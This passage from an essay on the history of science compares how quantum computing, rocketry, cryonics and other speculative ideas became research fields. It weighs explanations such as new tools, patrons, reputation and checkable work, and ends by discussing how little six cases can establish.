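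The tools prediction fails here, at least if a tool means an instrument, because the field grew after a proof that required no new equipment. A defender could count the proof as the missing evidence, but then almost any exciting discovery would qualify. Hardware mattered later. Ichikawa found that the number of papers a year was roughly flat from 2004 to 2013 and rose quickly after 2014, when experimenters first made components with error rates below the limit theorists had set.

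(The jump in 1994 depends somewhat on how one counts. *Development of research network on Quantum Annealing Computation and Information* (2022) fitted Google Scholar results from 1980 to 2021 with a single smooth curve that doubles about every 3.7 years. A curve fitted over four decades can easily hide a change in a few early years, when the numbers were tiny, so this is only mild evidence against a turning point.)

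Reputation did have some influence. Shor told nobody that he was trying to solve a practical problem with a quantum computer, because he thought it "such a crazy, far-out idea" (Zierler 2025, *Peter Shor on the genesis of Shor's algorithm*). But Feynman's reputation helped quantum computing in its first decade no more than it had helped nanotechnology. The field also kept growing despite eminent critics. Serge Haroche, who later won a Nobel Prize, and a colleague called it "the experimenter's nightmare". Smalley's criticism of molecular manufacturing seems to have done more harm. One difference is that theorists could answer Landauer with a proof, whereas Drexler had no experiment to answer Smalley.

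Funding for quantum computing came after Shor discovered a fast factoring method, which counts against patrons as the original cause. *A Re-evaluation of Shor's Algorithm* reports that just before the discovery, some researchers wrote that such a method would be "a good way of pumping funding" into building a quantum computer.

The hindsight prediction also fits the evidence poorly. Shor looked up the papers by Feynman and Deutsch in the Bell Labs library before he made his discovery, when the field had achieved almost nothing. The 1981 meeting fits the prediction better. IBM Research's *Celebrating the 40-year anniversary of the Physics of Computation Conference* says that some people there did not take the meeting very seriously, and that it now serves scientists who want a history for their field. Much the same happened to Feynman's earlier talk.

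### Rocketry

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a schoolteacher in provincial Russia, published a theory of space travel by rocket in 1903. Few people saw it, partly because the authorities seized the journal over a different article. The American physicist Robert Goddard was better placed. In 1916 he showed by experiment that a rocket works in a vacuum, and the following year the Smithsonian Institution gave him $5,000 to continue.

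Goddard's report, dated 1919, reached the public in January 1920. It was mostly about studying the upper atmosphere, but it included a calculation for sending a rocket to the Moon. A *New York Times* editorial, quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *The Misunderstood Professor*, claimed that a rocket in space would have nothing to push against and said Goddard seemed to lack "the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools". Goddard had already disproved this claim by experiment. The newspaper published a correction on 17 July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon.

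Universities could be just as dismissive. Hermann Oberth submitted a doctoral dissertation on rockets in 1922, and his advisers rejected it. According to *Breaking the Chains of Gravity*, they considered spaceflight a subject for science fiction. Oberth gave up on academia and published the work as a book in 1923.

Enthusiasts then formed societies in Moscow in 1924, Breslau in 1927 and New York in 1930. The German army started a small rocket programme in 1931, partly because the Treaty of Versailles did not forbid rockets, and hired several members of the German society, including the young Wernher von Braun. By 1944 it had the V-2, which could hit a city nearly 200 miles away. After the war the American and Soviet governments took over the designs and many of the engineers, and the first satellite went up in 1957.

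Rocketry is the best case for the patrons' explanation. Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket, in 1926, flew no more than about 60 metres, and the amateur societies could afford only small rockets. Rockets improved rapidly once the army funded the work. The army wanted long-range artillery, so professors' ridicule of spaceflight gave it no reason to withhold money.

The exclusion prediction fits the evidence less well. Rocketry grew despite its poor reputation, though that reputation affected where people worked and what they called their work. When a group at the California Institute of Technology began military rocket research in 1939, it avoided the word "rocket" and spoke of "jets". The organisation is still called the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Stan Williams avoided the word "nanotechnology" at Hewlett-Packard for a similar reason.

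Tsiolkovsky's later career fits poorly with the hindsight explanation. According to Siddiqi's *Deep Impact* (2004), the newspaper *Izvestiia* reported on Oberth's book and Goddard's plans in October 1923. Tsiolkovsky was bitter that foreigners were getting the credit, and within weeks he had his 1903 work reprinted. The early text therefore returned before any liquid-fuelled rocket had flown. However, he reprinted it to claim priority, which is the kind of motive that supporters of the hindsight explanation emphasise.

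Siddiqi also shows that public interest can get far ahead of research. Soviet newspapers reported that Goddard would hit the Moon on 4 July 1924. He had no such rocket, but that October so many people came to a Moscow lecture about the launch that mounted police had to control the crowd. The fad died out in the mid-1930s, as serious military work on rockets was starting in Germany.

### Cryonics

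Cryonics has had advocates and wealthy donors for decades and has remained tiny, which is not what the patron explanation predicts. But Muehlhauser concluded from his case studies that most of the obvious ways to build up a young academic field, such as paying for conferences, fellowships and professorships, often work.

The tools and exclusion explanations both fit cryonics well, since it has neither a working method nor the respect of cryobiologists. Quantum computing also had no working technology in 1994, but it grew. Its greater respectability could explain the difference, which would favour exclusion, but so could the remarkable proof it had just produced, since cryonics had nothing comparable.

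### Whether checkable work explains more

The comparison suggests a fifth explanation, that an idea may return when researchers can do work on it that other people can check, even though the technology doesn't exist. Mathematicians could check Shor's proof without a quantum computer, and biologists could count Kenyon's surviving worms without being able to lengthen anyone's life. A new instrument can make such work possible, but so can a definition or an animal that is easy to study.

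This would explain why Drexler's ideas spread among protein designers, who could test their part of the plan, but not among people who wanted to build nanofactories. It also fits Snodin's finding that all the successful fields had early prototypes, since other people can examine a prototype.

If being able to do checkable work were enough by itself to raise interest, interest should rise soon after such work becomes possible. The dates below are rough, and the third column gives the latest year by which such work was clearly possible.

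| Case | Work that others could check | Possible by | Interest grew from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building with atoms | Moving atoms with a microscope | 1990 | 1992 |
| Rocketry | Small test firings | 1915 | 1923 |
| Quantum computing | Proofs about an ideal machine | 1985 | 1994 |
| Radical life extension | Lifespans of mutant worms | 1981 | 1993 |
| Superintelligence | Mathematical models of self-improvement | 1965 | 1993 |
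| Cryonics | Freezing and reviving organs and animals | 1964 | No comparable rise |

Only one of the gaps is under five years, so the opportunity was plainly not enough.

The best counterexample comes from quantum computing, the case that suggested the explanation in the first place. Theorists could prove things about quantum computers for nine years before many people cared. Shortly before Shor's discovery, Daniel Simon proved that a quantum computer could solve a certain artificial problem exponentially faster than an ordinary one. He submitted the proof to one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, and the programme committee rejected it. Shor was on the committee, and told Zierler that the attitude was "do we really want another of these crazy quantum computing papers". (In the interview Shor regretted not having argued for the paper, but in his later memoir he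 wrote that he had argued for it.)

Simon's proof was as checkable as Shor's, and Shor built on it. But Simon's problem had no obvious use, while factoring mattered for encryption. A checkable result seems to attract wide attention only if people outside the field also care about the answer.

The history of the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen supports the same conclusion. In 1964 John Bell worked out how an experiment could test the claim behind the paper, and anyone could check his mathematics. But citations of the 1935 paper did not surge until the late 1980s, after better lasers had made decisive experiments possible. The tools explanation fits this case better because a checkable proof was not enough for most physicists.

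Superintelligence raises the opposite problem, because interest in it returned with very little checkable work. Solomonoff's equations attracted few followers, while Vinge's essay and Bostrom's book reached large audiences mainly through argument. Readers can check whether those arguments are valid, but philosophers still dispute their premises, whereas mathematicians accept Shor's proof.

Even so, checkable work explains somewhat more than any of the other four explanations does by itself. It explains why quantum computing grew without hardware, and why scientists tend to take up the testable parts of an idea and leave the rest. Checkable work helps a field grow, but it is not sufficient and may not even be necessary. This explanation also has an unfair advantage over the others because it was drawn from these cases, so it was bound to fit some of them.

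### How much six cases can show

A single case can refute a claim that something is always necessary or always enough. Quantum computing grew as a field before it had hardware, so hardware isn't necessary for growth. Cryonics shows that devoted patrons aren't enough, and rocketry shows that ridicule isn't always fatal to a field. These conclusions are fairly safe because they depend on a few well-documented dates.

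Six cases are too few to show which explanation matters most. An explanation unrelated to the real causes, with a one-half probability of fitting each case, would still fit at least five of the six about 11 per cent of the time. With five such explanations, all independent, the chance that at least one does this well is about 44 per cent. A good score would therefore be weak evidence, even if it were easy to judge whether an explanation fits each case.

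The cases are not independent. Feynman helped start two of them, and many of the same people promoted superintelligence, molecular manufacturing and cryonics. Most of the cases are also famous, and only cryonics has clearly failed to grow. Causes can also combine. In rocketry, amateurs kept the subject going and trained some of the engineers the army then paid, so the question of whether enthusiasm or money mattered more may have no good answer.

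A better test would start with a list of speculative proposals compiled before anyone knew the outcomes. The series that published Haldane and Bernal would be a reasonable source. Researchers could record when each proposal became testable, who supported it and who funded it, and only then check which ones had returned.
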